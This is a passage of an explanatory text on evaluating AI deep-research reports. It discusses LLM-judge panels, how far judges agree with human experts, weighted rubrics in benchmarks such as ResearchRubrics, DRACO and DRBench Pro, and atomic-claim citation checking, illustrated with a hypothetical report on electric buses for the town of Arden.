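A panel averages the scores of several different models. Neither Yorke nor Dalerci and colleagues tested one, although Dalerci and colleagues consider it a promising next step. The case for panels rests on their finding that judges differ from one another more than each differs from itself. Suppose that on a ten-point scale the judges' personal biases have a standard deviation $\sigma_J$ of 0.9 and the noise between runs has a standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of 0.3. If the biases are independent, the average over $J$ judges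 with $R$ runs each has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{JR}}$$

One run of one judge gives 0.95. Running that judge five times improves this only slightly, to 0.91, while running five different judges once each improves it to 0.42 with the same number of calls. A panel also limits the damage from an unusual judge. GPT-6 Luna, for example, would have only a third of the weight on a panel of three.

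The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the judges are independent. Models learn from similar texts, and some come from the same developer, so their biases probably overlap. If every judge adds a point because a report is fluent and full of figures, the panel's average is a point too high no matter how many judges it has.

The individual scores are worth publishing along with the average. OmniChem's report would get an average of 86 from its panel, which looks like mild approval, but a reader who saw that the judges disagreed on accuracy, with marks of 18, 22 and 25, would know to check the facts. Agreement is less informative, since even five judges can't check Arden's battery claim without opening the cited page.

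## Whose judgement should a score match?

To show that an AI judge works, developers usually compare its judgements with people's. Du and colleagues, for example, call DeepResearch Bench's methods "highly aligned with expert judges". But experts often disagree about research reports, so no judge can match all of them.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) measured this disagreement by having three experts pick the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Their kappa was 0.43 overall, ranging from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts.

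### What a match with people proves

The same paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for any model trained on these choices. In principle, a judge can do better. If each expert independently prefers report A with probability $p$, two experts agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while a judge that always picks A agrees with an expert with probability $p$. When $p$ is 0.8, the experts agree with each other 68% of the time and with the judge 80% of the time. A judge can therefore exceed the experts' agreement rate by predicting the more popular choice, which is another reason to be cautious about comparing RACE's 71% with the experts' 68%.

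Disagreement among people can also hide a judge's mistakes. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, even a coin toss will match one of them. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a Claude model decide whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that five people had already answered. Overall, the model agreed with the majority (alpha 0.72) about as well as the people agreed with one another (0.70). But on 11% of the questions where all five people agreed, the model gave a different answer, which was probably wrong. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't.

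### Leaving out the tasks that divided the experts

Du and colleagues dealt with disagreement by removing some tasks from part of their validation. Three experts had scored four reports on each task, and the researchers measured the experts' consistency with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

$$ICC = \frac{MSB - MSW}{MSB + (k-1)\,MSW}$$

Here $k$ is the number of experts, $MSB$ measures how far apart the reports' average scores are, and $MSW$ measures how far apart the experts' scores for the same report are. The ICC is 1 if the experts agree on every report's score and those scores differ between reports. It is negative if $MSW$ is larger than $MSB$. The table shows three invented tasks, with each report's scores from experts 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

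| Report | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 10 | 5, 7, 9 | 10, 7, 4 |
| B | 7, 8, 6 | 8, 6, 4 | 9, 6, 3 |
| C | 6, 4, 5 | 4, 8, 6 | 8, 5, 2 |
| D | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 3, 5 | 7, 4, 1 |
| MSB | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| MSW | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| ICC | 0.86 | −0.20 | −0.17 |

Thirteen of the 50 tasks had a negative ICC. For each of the remaining 37, Du and colleagues calculated the correlation between RACE's scores and the experts' average scores. The mean correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.40 for the plain prompt.

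A filter like this makes sense because the experts disagree so much on Task 2 that their average is a poor target for any judge. The filter also uses only the experts' scores, so it doesn't favor tasks where RACE did well.

However, a cutoff at zero sorts the tasks imperfectly. If three experts scored four reports at random, the ICC would still be positive about 44% of the time (assuming normally distributed scores), so some tasks without real agreement probably remain among the 37. The filter can also remove tasks on which the experts agree. On Task 3, all three ranked the reports in the same order, but one was much stricter than another, and this version of the ICC counts differences in strictness as disagreement.

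The claim that RACE matches experts as well as they match one another is based on all 50 tasks, so the removal doesn't inflate it. But the removal does make the claim less impressive, because Du and colleagues considered the experts too inconsistent on about a quarter of the tasks for their average to be used in the per-task correlations, yet those tasks still count towards the 71% and the 68%. Recalculating both figures on the other 37 tasks would be a better test. The correlation of 0.60 doesn't establish human-level agreement either, because there is no matching figure for one expert against the others. It also doesn't measure agreement on questions that divide experts, which real users will ask too.

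### A case study with five experts

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang and colleagues examined what human preferences can show about a judge. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real computer science questions. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores a report by averaging four percentages: necessary points that the report covers, paragraphs that are relevant, claims that are fully supported, and citations that support their claims.

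Five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, compared reports from six systems, three reports at a time.

| Setting | Questions | Task | Pairs of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 200, assigned at random | Rank the reports by overall preference | 600 |
| Near-experts | 20, which they chose because the topic was in or near their field | Grade each quality, then rank the reports | 60 |
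| Deep experts | 25, which they wrote themselves on topics they knew intimately | Grade each quality, then rank the reports | 75 |

On the random questions, two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs, and the judge agreed with the experts on 51.6%. Both figures are low partly because the experts could declare ties, and a tie from only one of them counted as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit for such cases would raise the experts' agreement to 82.9%. That figure must involve some other adjustment, because even half credit for every disagreement would give only 77.5%.

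The judge agreed with the experts more closely when ranking systems than when ranking individual reports. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for the six systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Much of the mismatch came from Elicit, which the experts ranked fifth and the benchmark second. Without Elicit, tau for the systems rose to 0.70. The experts may have marked Elicit down because the researchers had converted all the reports to a common format.

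The experts' overall preferences were a poor test of the judge's separate measures. The next table shows how often each measure agreed with those preferences and with the experts' grades for the same quality.

| Judge's measure | Near-experts: preference | Near-experts: same quality | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary points covered | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
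| Relevant paragraphs | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Claims with full support | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citations that support their claims | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

The coverage measure's agreement with the experts more than doubled when they graded coverage itself rather than giving an overall preference. Tested only against overall preferences, the measure would have seemed nearly useless.

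The effect of expertise is less certain. The judge's total score agreed with near-experts' preferences on 65.0% of 60 pairs and with deep experts' preferences on 57.3% of 75 pairs, and Hwang and colleagues infer that AI judges resemble near-experts more closely. But with so few pairs, this gap could easily be chance, and the two settings also used different questions and partly different systems. A follow-up supports the inference somewhat. When experts reviewed 151 cases in which the judge had disagreed with them about relevance, near-experts more often switched to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

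Agreement rates also depend on which systems a study compares. In comparisons between the best and worst of the six systems, the experts agreed with each other 73.1% of the time and with the judge 83.7% of the time. In comparisons between the best two, those rates fell to 55.3% and 43.4%. Replacing the judge made less difference. Other models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the experts between 51.5% and 57.1% of the time.

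Hwang and colleagues conclude that pairwise preferences are good enough for ranking whole systems. To test a particular measure, they recommend having people grade the same quality as the judge, under the same instructions. If that requires deep knowledge, the graders should be specialists, ideally working on questions they wrote themselves. Near-experts may be better if the judge is meant to predict what a general user would think. This advice is based on five people and one academic field, but the argument for giving people and the judge the same task doesn't depend on sample size.

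### When a grader misses an error

Experts can disagree about a report because one of them missed an error, because they weigh the same qualities differently, or because they need different things from it. Only the first kind of disagreement has the same correct answer for every reader.

Suppose one grader gives the Arden report 8 out of 10, and another gives it 5 after noticing that it swaps the findings for the hill and valley routes. The source should settle the disagreement, since it states which routes reduced the buses' range more.

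Experts often miss such errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check claims in research reports on topics in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four fifths of these test claims contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%.

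The researchers then had AI agents challenge the experts' labels with evidence, and the experts decided whether to change them. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. People are evidently much better at deciding between two documented arguments than at finding every error alone.

Experts also seem to disagree less about facts than about importance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed comments from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Two scientists assessed each of 908 comments, and they agreed on whether the comment was correct 85.8% of the time. The kappa was only 0.28, because one verdict was far more common than the other and much of the agreement could be chance. On a measure less sensitive to this imbalance, agreement was almost perfect for correctness but only moderate for significance.

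Two graders can agree and still miss an error. If neither has heard of the grid company's letter, both will miss the most serious fault in the Arden report, and both may give it an 8.

### When graders weigh qualities differently

Two graders can notice the same faults and still prefer different reports. Suppose two members of Arden's council agree that the council's report deserves 4 for reasoning and 9 for readability, while a rival report deserves 8 and 6. The member who gives reasoning 70% of the weight and readability 30% scores the reports 5.5 and 7.4 and prefers the rival, while the member who reverses those weights scores them 7.5 and 6.6 and prefers the council's. They might persuade each other by discussing what a bad decision would cost, but no source can show that 70% is the correct weight.

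Hwang and colleagues found this pattern when they compared each expert's preferences with the same expert's grades. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed relevance and the share of claims with full support. The researchers conclude that much of the variation in preferences comes from different ideas of what makes a good answer, so more careful grading wouldn't remove it.

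### When readers need different reports

Arden's finance officer may need the total cost over ten years, while the depot manager needs to know how many buses will be ready each morning. A report could serve one well and be almost useless to the other. Even if both asked for special attention to "reliability", the finance officer might mean predictable costs and the manager buses that don't break down.

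Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, studied how agents handle such vague priorities. They asked two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. They used one prompt with a request for special attention to long-term growth potential, one with the same request for long-term resilience, and one with no priority. Each agent ran each prompt six times, producing 36 reports in total.

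Of the 24 reports given a priority, 21 focused on it, but their criteria differed. Six of the reports given the growth priority named a company with stronger growth prospects. The OpenAI agent chose Microsoft in four of them, taking risk or predictability into account, and the Anthropic agent chose Alphabet in the other two, based on how fast each company was growing. On resilience, all nine reports that named a winner chose Microsoft, though the OpenAI agent relied on Microsoft's lower exposure to economic and advertising cycles and the Anthropic agent on its credit ratings.

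A grader who checked only whether a report focused on growth would pass five of the six reports, and at least one of those five favoured each company. Yet an investor who wanted steady growth and one who wanted fast growth would have reason to prefer different reports, even if every figure were correct. The study can't show how often this matters, since it covered one comparison on one day and Sharma and Suchdev didn't ask any users what they had meant. They suggest that agents show users the proposed criteria before the research starts. This would also let graders check the report against criteria the user had approved.

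Benchmark designers have responded to differences between readers in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues require the tasks in LiveResearchBench to be unambiguous, so that all users interpret them the same way. This makes scores easier to compare but excludes many ordinary requests. *Towards Personalized Deep Research* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a benchmark for how well agents adapt a report to its user.

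### Tuning a judge to three people

Developers can also change a judge until its scores match those of a particular group. For *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), Fan, Niu and colleagues collected 120 questions and generated a report on each with Alibaba's Qwen agent. Three experts scored the reports for quality, redundancy and factuality. The researchers then adjusted the judge's prompts by hand until its scores came close to the experts' averages.

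They measured the remaining gap by averaging the absolute difference between the judge's score and the experts' over the $N = 120$ reports:

$$MAD = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| S_{judge}(r_i) - S_{experts}(r_i) \right|$$

The gap between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.72 points for quality and 0.31 for redundancy, both on scales from 0 to 4, and 0.29 for factuality on a scale two points wide. But the researchers had used the same 120 reports to adjust the prompts, so the figures show how well the adjustment worked, not how well the judge would do on new reports. A small gap also doesn't prove that the judge can tell good reports from bad ones. If the experts gave every report between 3 and 4, a program that always answered 3.5 would never be off by more than half a point.

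Fan and colleagues did run a second check with new reports. They used different models to generate three reports for each question and had experts rank them. The judge's rankings matched the experts' in 61.11% of cases. This is better evidence, but it reused the 120 questions from the adjustment. It's also unclear what counted as a case. No whole number out of 120 gives 61.11%, but 220 out of 360 does, so the researchers may have counted pairs of reports or the rank of each report. Random guessing would be right half the time on pairs and a third of the time on ranks.

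The judge may still work well on new questions, since adjusting a few prompts by hand leaves less room for overfitting than training a model does. To find out, the researchers could have adjusted the prompts on 80 questions and tested them on the other 40. Using three different experts for the test would have shown whether the judge's scores reflected the quality of reports in general or only the tastes of the original three.

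### What an average hides

Subjective scores are legitimate evidence of how useful a report is. If Arden's council finds a report confusing, the report has failed in a way that a fact-check would not reveal. A company choosing between two agents also has good reason to consider which one its staff prefer. Elangovan and colleagues argue that variation in such scores can be information worth keeping. For questions of perception, they propose comparing the full distribution of the AI judge's scores with that of people's scores.

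Most studies instead reduce the scores to a single verdict. In the expert assessment for *DRBench Pro*, three annotators rated each of 72 reports from 1 to 10, and the mean of their ratings was the human reference. Averaging makes sense if the differences between annotators are random, but less sense if one of them has found a serious error or has different needs. Scores of 9, 9 and 3 have the same mean as 7, 7 and 7, and the 3 might come from the only grader who knew that the depot can charge just six buses a night.

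In *ReportLogic* (2026), three annotators compare two reports on each aspect of their logic. If they reach no majority, or if their disagreement points to a real ambiguity, an expert reviews the reports and the annotators' reasons, then decides. Those reasons can help the expert correct for an error that an annotator missed. But if the annotators disagree because they have different priorities, the verdict depends on the expert's priorities.

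The average also depends on who the graders are. Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people and gave each of them at most three tasks, so the group of three that set the standard varied between tasks. That brings in more perspectives, but a group of academics might still reward a thorough literature review that a depot manager wouldn't read. If a benchmark published each grader's scores, background and reasons alongside the average, Arden's council could give more weight to the graders whose needs were closest to its own.

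## Do detailed rubrics fix the problem?

Graders may weigh qualities differently, but a rubric can set the weights before anyone reads the report. It is a list of criteria for one task, and the judge marks each one as met or not met instead of scoring the whole report at once. For a report on electric buses, one criterion might be whether it gives the number of buses the depot can charge each night.

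RACE also splits its score into criteria, but the judge rates each one from 0 to 10. A judge can often answer a narrow yes-or-no question from a single passage, and the verdicts show what the report lacks.

### From verdicts to a score

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, published 101 research requests with 20 to 43 criteria each. Every criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Weights of 4 and 5, positive or negative, mark what is essential, and smaller ones mark what is merely desirable. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, such as a factual error or padding. The judge gives each criterion a mark $m_i$ of 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if the report partially satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. With weights $w_i$, the score is

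$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

The denominator contains only the positive weights, so a report with every listed merit and none of the listed faults scores 100%. A report with enough faults can score below zero.

One request is about whether social media has done society more good than harm. A report earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for mentioning a law or regulation, and it loses 4 for sweeping claims without citations. Suppose a report covers five areas, mentions no law and partially commits the fault. It gets 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 points out of 8, or 37.5%. Sharma and colleagues also tried a version without partial credit, in which "partially satisfied" counts as "not satisfied". This version gives no points for partial merits, but it also removes the penalty for partial faults, so the same report gets 5 out of 8, or 62.5%.

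Partial credit also makes it harder for a judge to match people. Sharma and colleagues had nine annotators grade 303 reports and compared their verdicts with the judges' using Macro-F1, which calculates $F_1$ separately for each possible verdict and averages the results. The judges' Macro-F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts but only 0.53 to 0.57 with three, when partial credit was allowed. Some of this drop is expected, since matching by luck is harder with three options. Partial credit also didn't change the ranking of the three agents in the study, so it added little.

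Other benchmarks differ widely in how they penalize faults. ResearcherBench, which *Autorubric* (2026) describes, has 931 criteria for 65 questions, all with positive weights, so a report can add any number of false statements without losing a point, as long as it still meets the same criteria. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, has 415 negative criteria among its 3,934, with a penalty of up to 500 points for dangerous medical recommendations. Its scores can't fall below zero, but one such penalty can cancel all the points a report has earned.

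### A perfect score for Arden

Suppose Arden's council writes four criteria before its report arrives.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to replace the diesel buses, and how fast | +5 | Satisfied | 5 |
| Compares the running costs of electric and diesel buses | +4 | Satisfied | 4 |
| Compares the range of electric buses on hill and valley routes | +3 | Satisfied | 3 |
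| Gives a service life for the batteries without a citation | −4 | Not satisfied | 0 |

The report gets 12 out of 12 points, although it has the hills and valleys the wrong way round. The third criterion requires a comparison but doesn't specify the correct result. The battery claim avoids the penalty because it has a citation, though the cited page doesn't support it. No criterion covers the grid connection or the false conclusion about savings.

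More specific criteria would catch more of these faults. Suppose the third criterion required the report to state that the buses lose more range on the hills, and a fifth gave 5 points for stating the limit of six buses a night. The score would drop to 9/17, or 53%. But to write these criteria, the council would have to know both facts already.

### Criteria from experts

Benchmark designers get that knowledge in several ways. The table includes the benchmarks already mentioned and DeepResearch Bench II, whose designers derived its criteria from articles by experts.

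| Benchmark | Source of the criteria | Tasks | Criteria | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | People, without AI help | 101 | 2,593 | 26 |
| DRACO | Experts, with AI help | 100 | 3,934 | 39 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Articles by experts | 132 | 9,430 | 71 |
| RubricAtlas | Many expert reports of the same type | 99 | 8,160 | 82 |
| DRBench Pro | Links between Wikipedia articles | 144 | 44,102 | 306 |

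For ResearchRubrics, one person drafted each request and its criteria, a second worked with the first to improve them, and a third made the final changes. These "experts" had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists. Google's agent scored highest, at 67.7%, followed by OpenAI's at 66.4% and Perplexity's at 56.6%. The agents failed most often on implicit requirements, points a well-informed reader would expect even though the request doesn't mention them. Arden's grid connection is an example. Agents have improved since then, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* gives its own agent a score of 79.83.

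The wording of the criteria matters too. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to the criteria, Macro-F1 rose by one to three points. When a language model rewrote and expanded the criteria, Macro-F1 fell by about 20 points, which the researchers attribute to changes in meaning and emphasis. The human graders probably used the original wording. If so, the AI judges were in effect applying different criteria.

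The 26 experts who wrote criteria for *DRACO* included doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. Each drafted a rubric with a language model in about 45 to 60 minutes, and another expert reviewed it. If Perplexity's agent then scored above 90%, the rubric went back for revision, which happened with about 45% of the tasks. The agent still came first, with 70.5%, although this rule probably made the benchmark harder for it in particular. But the tasks came from requests by Perplexity's own users, so a similar result on another company's tasks would be more convincing.

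Even with narrow criteria, scores depended on which model was the judge. The 70.5% score came from Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 gave the same agent 50.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 75.5%, although repeated runs of the main judge varied by only a few tenths of a point. All three judges ranked the same four systems highest, in the same order. Among lower-ranked systems, the order could change with the judge. OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points when Gemini was the judge but lost to it by 9.3 points when Sonnet was.

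### Criteria from expert reports

Existing expert reports contain research results, so drawing specific criteria from them can take less work. According to the LongCat report, DeepResearch Bench II took more than 400 hours of expert review. LongCat's agent scored 51.35 on it, compared with 79.83 on ResearchRubrics, so the same agent can look good or mediocre depending on how demanding the rubric is.

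A rubric based on one expert's article also reflects that expert's choices about what to cover. *RubricAtlas* measured this effect using 3,079 Chinese financial reports sorted into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers. Language models identified the questions that recurred within each type, and a typical report covered only about 54% of them. Grading agents only on the questions covered by one source report raised their completeness scores by 10.5 points and changed their ranking considerably (Kendall's tau with the ranking based on all the questions was 0.60).

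Each question in RubricAtlas has several required results, and each result has several yes-or-no checks. For example, one question is which strengths set an oil company apart from its competitors and whether those strengths can last. One required result is a comparison with named competitors, and its checks cover whether the report names them and gives comparable figures. A report that substitutes an easier comparison, such as one with an industry average, gets no credit for that result.

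In tests with altered reports, deleting an analysis lowered the score for the corresponding question, while padding produced no detectable increase. But the completeness score doesn't measure whether the analysis is correct, so a report could get full credit for a comparison in which every figure is wrong.

### Checklists and a panel of two

LiveResearchBench (Wang et al.) first tested a simple judge that scored reports from 1 to 5, with a description of what each score meant. It agreed with people less than half the time. With a scale from 0 to 10, agreement was still below 60%, even with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as judges. Once a model had judged a report to be good overall, it rarely examined the details.

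Wang and colleagues then had GPT-5 break each request into a checklist of questions, which people reviewed and corrected. For a request about the US market for business AI services, one question is whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 answer every question separately, and the final score is their average. To check for contradictions and missing citations, the same two models list the problems they find, and the report loses points for each one.

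| Quality | Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Checklist | 100.0% |
| Presentation | Checklist | 98.3% |
| Depth of analysis | Comparison with another report | 92.5% |
| Whether citations support their claims | Opening the cited pages | 87.1% |
| Whether claims have citations | List of problems | 85.9% |
| Consistency | List of problems | 82.0% |

These figures look far better than those for the plain judges, but Wang and colleagues measured them differently. For the checklists, a person first answered each question alone, then read the judges' answers and reasons and picked the judge or judges they preferred. The panel got credit if the person preferred either of its two members. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them always matches the person's answer, so the panel is almost certain to get credit.

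The 85.9% and 82.0% are the shares of the judges' reported problems that people accepted. They don't count problems the judges missed. The checklists probably improve the judging, since they make the judge look for specific things, but these numbers can't show by how much.

### Breadth and depth in DRBench Pro

Huang and colleagues automated the whole process for DRBench Pro. A program starts from a Wikipedia article, such as the one on the British television executive Lew Grade, and follows links for up to three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 chooses which links to keep, up to 50 from the first article and five from each later one. Each research task uses ten of the branches that start from the first article. The agent sees only a request, which Claude writes to cover the themes of those branches without listing their contents. Claude then turns every link into a criterion, which a report meets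 if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects.

Breadth is the average score of the ten branches, so each branch counts equally however many criteria it has. A report that covers three branches completely and ignores the other seven has a breadth of 30%. A count of the criteria met would not show whether a report covers many branches or explores a few in detail.

Depth gives more weight to the branches a report covers best, so this report would score much higher on it. Depth also rewards unbroken chains, so a report that covers the third link but skips the second gets only part of the credit for the third.

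The overall score for a task is the geometric mean of its breadth $B$ and depth $D$:

$$S = \sqrt{B \times D}$$

A report's overall score is the geometric mean of its breadth and depth, which penalises a report for being much weaker on one than the other. A breadth of 30% and a hypothetical depth of 80% give an overall score of 49%, compared with 55% for an ordinary average. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, with 53.09% for breadth, 61.91% for depth and 57.04% overall. Grok 4.5 came second with 50.98%.

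Huang and colleagues tested the judge by comparing 3,695 of its verdicts on 12 reports with human-reviewed labels. Macro-F1 was 0.893 with two possible verdicts and 0.806 with three. The two-verdict score is well above the 0.76 for ResearchRubrics, perhaps because it is easier to tell whether a report connects two named subjects than whether it reasons well.

### Does a tree of Wikipedia links represent what a reader needs?

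The judge applies the criteria much as people would (Macro-F1 of 0.893), but that doesn't establish that the criteria are the right ones. The best evidence that they are comes from three experts who rated 72 reports, six for each of 12 tasks. DRBench Pro's overall score had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ratings of overall quality, compared with 0.60 for the plain share of criteria met. This suggests that the tree structure captures something experts value.

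The individual criteria are harder to defend. In a sample of 24 tasks, about 80% of the subjects in the trees were three links away from the starting article. A reader who asks about a television executive may not care about a fact that distant, and an agent that leaves it out may be showing good judgement. Wikipedia's links are also meant to help people find related articles, not to identify what matters for a decision, such as the charging limit at Arden's depot, which no encyclopedia article would mention.

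The trees also depend on the model that builds them. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten tasks with Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 56.84% to 40.20%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Claude still came first, so its win doesn't depend entirely on the use of Claude's criteria. But a score of 57% can't mean that a report contains 57% of what a reader should know, because an equally plausible tree would give a very different percentage.

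A tree like this suits someone who wants an overview of a subject but is a weaker guide for someone with a decision to make, so a high score would give Arden's council little reassurance.

### How much criteria help a judge

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether criteria make judges more accurate. The table shows their eight judges' average accuracy on LongJudgeBench with a plain prompt and with criteria added.

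| Material | Plain prompt | With criteria | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports from DeepResearch Bench | 54.8% | 70.8% | +16.0 |
| Surveys of scientific literature: structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | +7.3 |
| New research reports with their original layout | 41.8% | 47.9% | +6.1 |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | +0.1 |
| Long solutions | 54.9% | 54.7% | −0.2 |
| Systematic reviews in medicine | 51.6% | 47.6% | −4.0 |
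| Surveys of scientific literature: content | 58.1% | 49.4% | −8.7 |

Criteria helped most with research reports, although some of that gain probably comes from breaking ties, as with RACE. Criteria didn't help with creative writing or the medical reviews, where the judges chose directly between two texts and so had fewer ties to break. But tie-breaking can't easily explain why criteria made judges better at ranking surveys by structure and worse at ranking the same surveys by content.

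All eight judges became less accurate on the medical reviews when given the criteria. The average drop was small, equivalent to about seven of the 180 tasks, but it shows that criteria don't always help. One possible cause is that the students who compared these reviews valued insights the criteria didn't mention, so a judge that followed the criteria would agree with the students less often.

### Errors that different judges share

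*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether different kinds of judge make the same errors, using 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion that people had already graded. Three of the judges were ordinary language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which output a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

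Although the models are very different, they often made the same mistakes. The researchers took the 84 errors about which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven sets of texts, and looked at how the three language models had graded the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors almost as often.

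These results weaken the case for panels of AI judges, since no panel in the study was reliably more accurate than the best single judge. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges also agreed with one another more than they did with people. *RubricAtlas* found the same pattern with financial reports. Its two judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, but their kappas with one of the paper's authors, a finance student, were only 0.49 and 0.43. Agreement between AI judges is therefore weak evidence that their verdicts are right.

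The judges aren't always at fault. In one set of essays by English learners, people gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, while Jev and the language models did so in at most 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect the people followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, clearer criteria might remove some of the shared errors. The texts in the sets with graded scales had at most 1,114 words, so the rates for full research reports could be quite different.

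### What rubrics still miss

The most basic limit of rubrics is that a report loses no points for a fault or omission that no criterion covers. *Rubricon* (2026) addresses this by looking for requirements in the request that the rubric doesn't fully enforce and turning each into a new criterion. That wouldn't help Arden, because the council's request never mentioned the grid.

Generating more criteria doesn't solve the problem by itself either. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) found that automatic generators already identify most of the requirements, but the method for choosing a shortlist often misses the ones that add something new. With a shortlist of 60 criteria, this gap was 52.7 percentage points.

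RubricAtlas's approach is more promising for cases like Arden's. Reports on other towns' electric buses wouldn't mention Arden's grid company, but many would probably discuss whether the depot had enough power. A criterion based on those reports would expose the omission even if whoever wrote it had never heard of the letter.

A rubric can also be too narrow. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) warns against strict requirements that neither the request nor common sense implies, because they penalise good answers. If a criterion required Arden's report to recommend buying six buses now, an equally sensible plan to wait three years would fail. A criterion can instead require an analysis, such as a timetable that fits the charging limit, without prescribing its conclusion.

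Criteria that contain facts go out of date. The limit of six buses a night would become wrong as soon as the new connection was ready. LiveResearchBench inserts the date of the test into its requests, and its criteria mostly specify what information a report must give without stating the answer. RubricAtlas leaves companies and dates out of its criteria. Such criteria stay valid longer, but a grader can't use them to tell a correct figure from an invented one. Designers who want to check the facts have to keep updating their criteria.

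Detailed criteria also take a lot of work to write. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request. A benchmark can use the same criteria for many agents over many years, but Arden's council would use its criteria for only one report. Drafting with a language model, as the experts for *DRACO* did, reduces the work. Automatic generation reduces it further, enough for developers to use rubrics as training rewards, as in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Applying the criteria can be cheap. Jev graded all 5,003 items for about six cents, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much.

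Finally, many criteria give a report points for mentioning something, whether or not what it says is true. Negative criteria help when their writer can predict the error. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) makes some errors easier to predict by planting traps in its tasks. It also adds verifiers to its expert rubrics. About half of DRACO's criteria concern factual accuracy, so a report can lose points for a wrong figure if that figure is on the list. But Arden's 5,000-word report contains about 200 claims, too many for a list of 39 criteria to cover. *DEER* (2025) therefore adds a separate check of a report's claims.

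## Can a report's claims be checked one by one?

*DEER*'s separate check splits a report into single claims and compares each one with evidence. The best-known early version of this method is *FActScore*, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023 as a measure of factual precision in long texts. It breaks a text into atomic facts (statements with one piece of information each) and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. If $A_r$ is the set of claims in report $r$ and $C$ is the source, the score is

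$$F(r) = \frac{1}{|A_r|} \sum_{a \in A_r} \mathbb{1}\left[C \text{ supports } a\right]$$

For deep research reports, the checker usually replaces the single trusted source with the pages that the report itself cites.

### From a paragraph to a list of verdicts

Suppose one passage of the Arden report reads: "The new buses would run on lithium batteries. They will last twelve years, and each kilometre is cheaper on battery power than on diesel." A checker first splits the second sentence into two claims. "They will last twelve years" could refer to the buses or the batteries, so the checker rewrites it as "The batteries of the new buses will last twelve years." If the claim about running costs reappears in the summary and conclusion, the checker keeps only one copy, because otherwise an agent could raise its score by repeating well-sourced claims. Finally, the checker fetches the page cited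 for each claim and decides whether it supports the claim.

FACT, the citation check that Du and colleagues use alongside RACE, follows these steps with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model extracts each statement with the web address attached to it. Where several statements with the same address describe exactly the same fact, it keeps one of them. A program then retrieves the page's text, and the model answers "support" or "not support". If a report has $n$ distinct pairs of a statement and an address, and the pages support $s$ of them, then

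$$\text{Citation accuracy} = \frac{s}{n}$$

The second measure, effective citations, is the average of $s$ over all tasks. If the Arden report has 50 such pairs and the pages support 46, its citation accuracy is 92% and it contributes 46 effective citations. Statements without a citation affect neither number.

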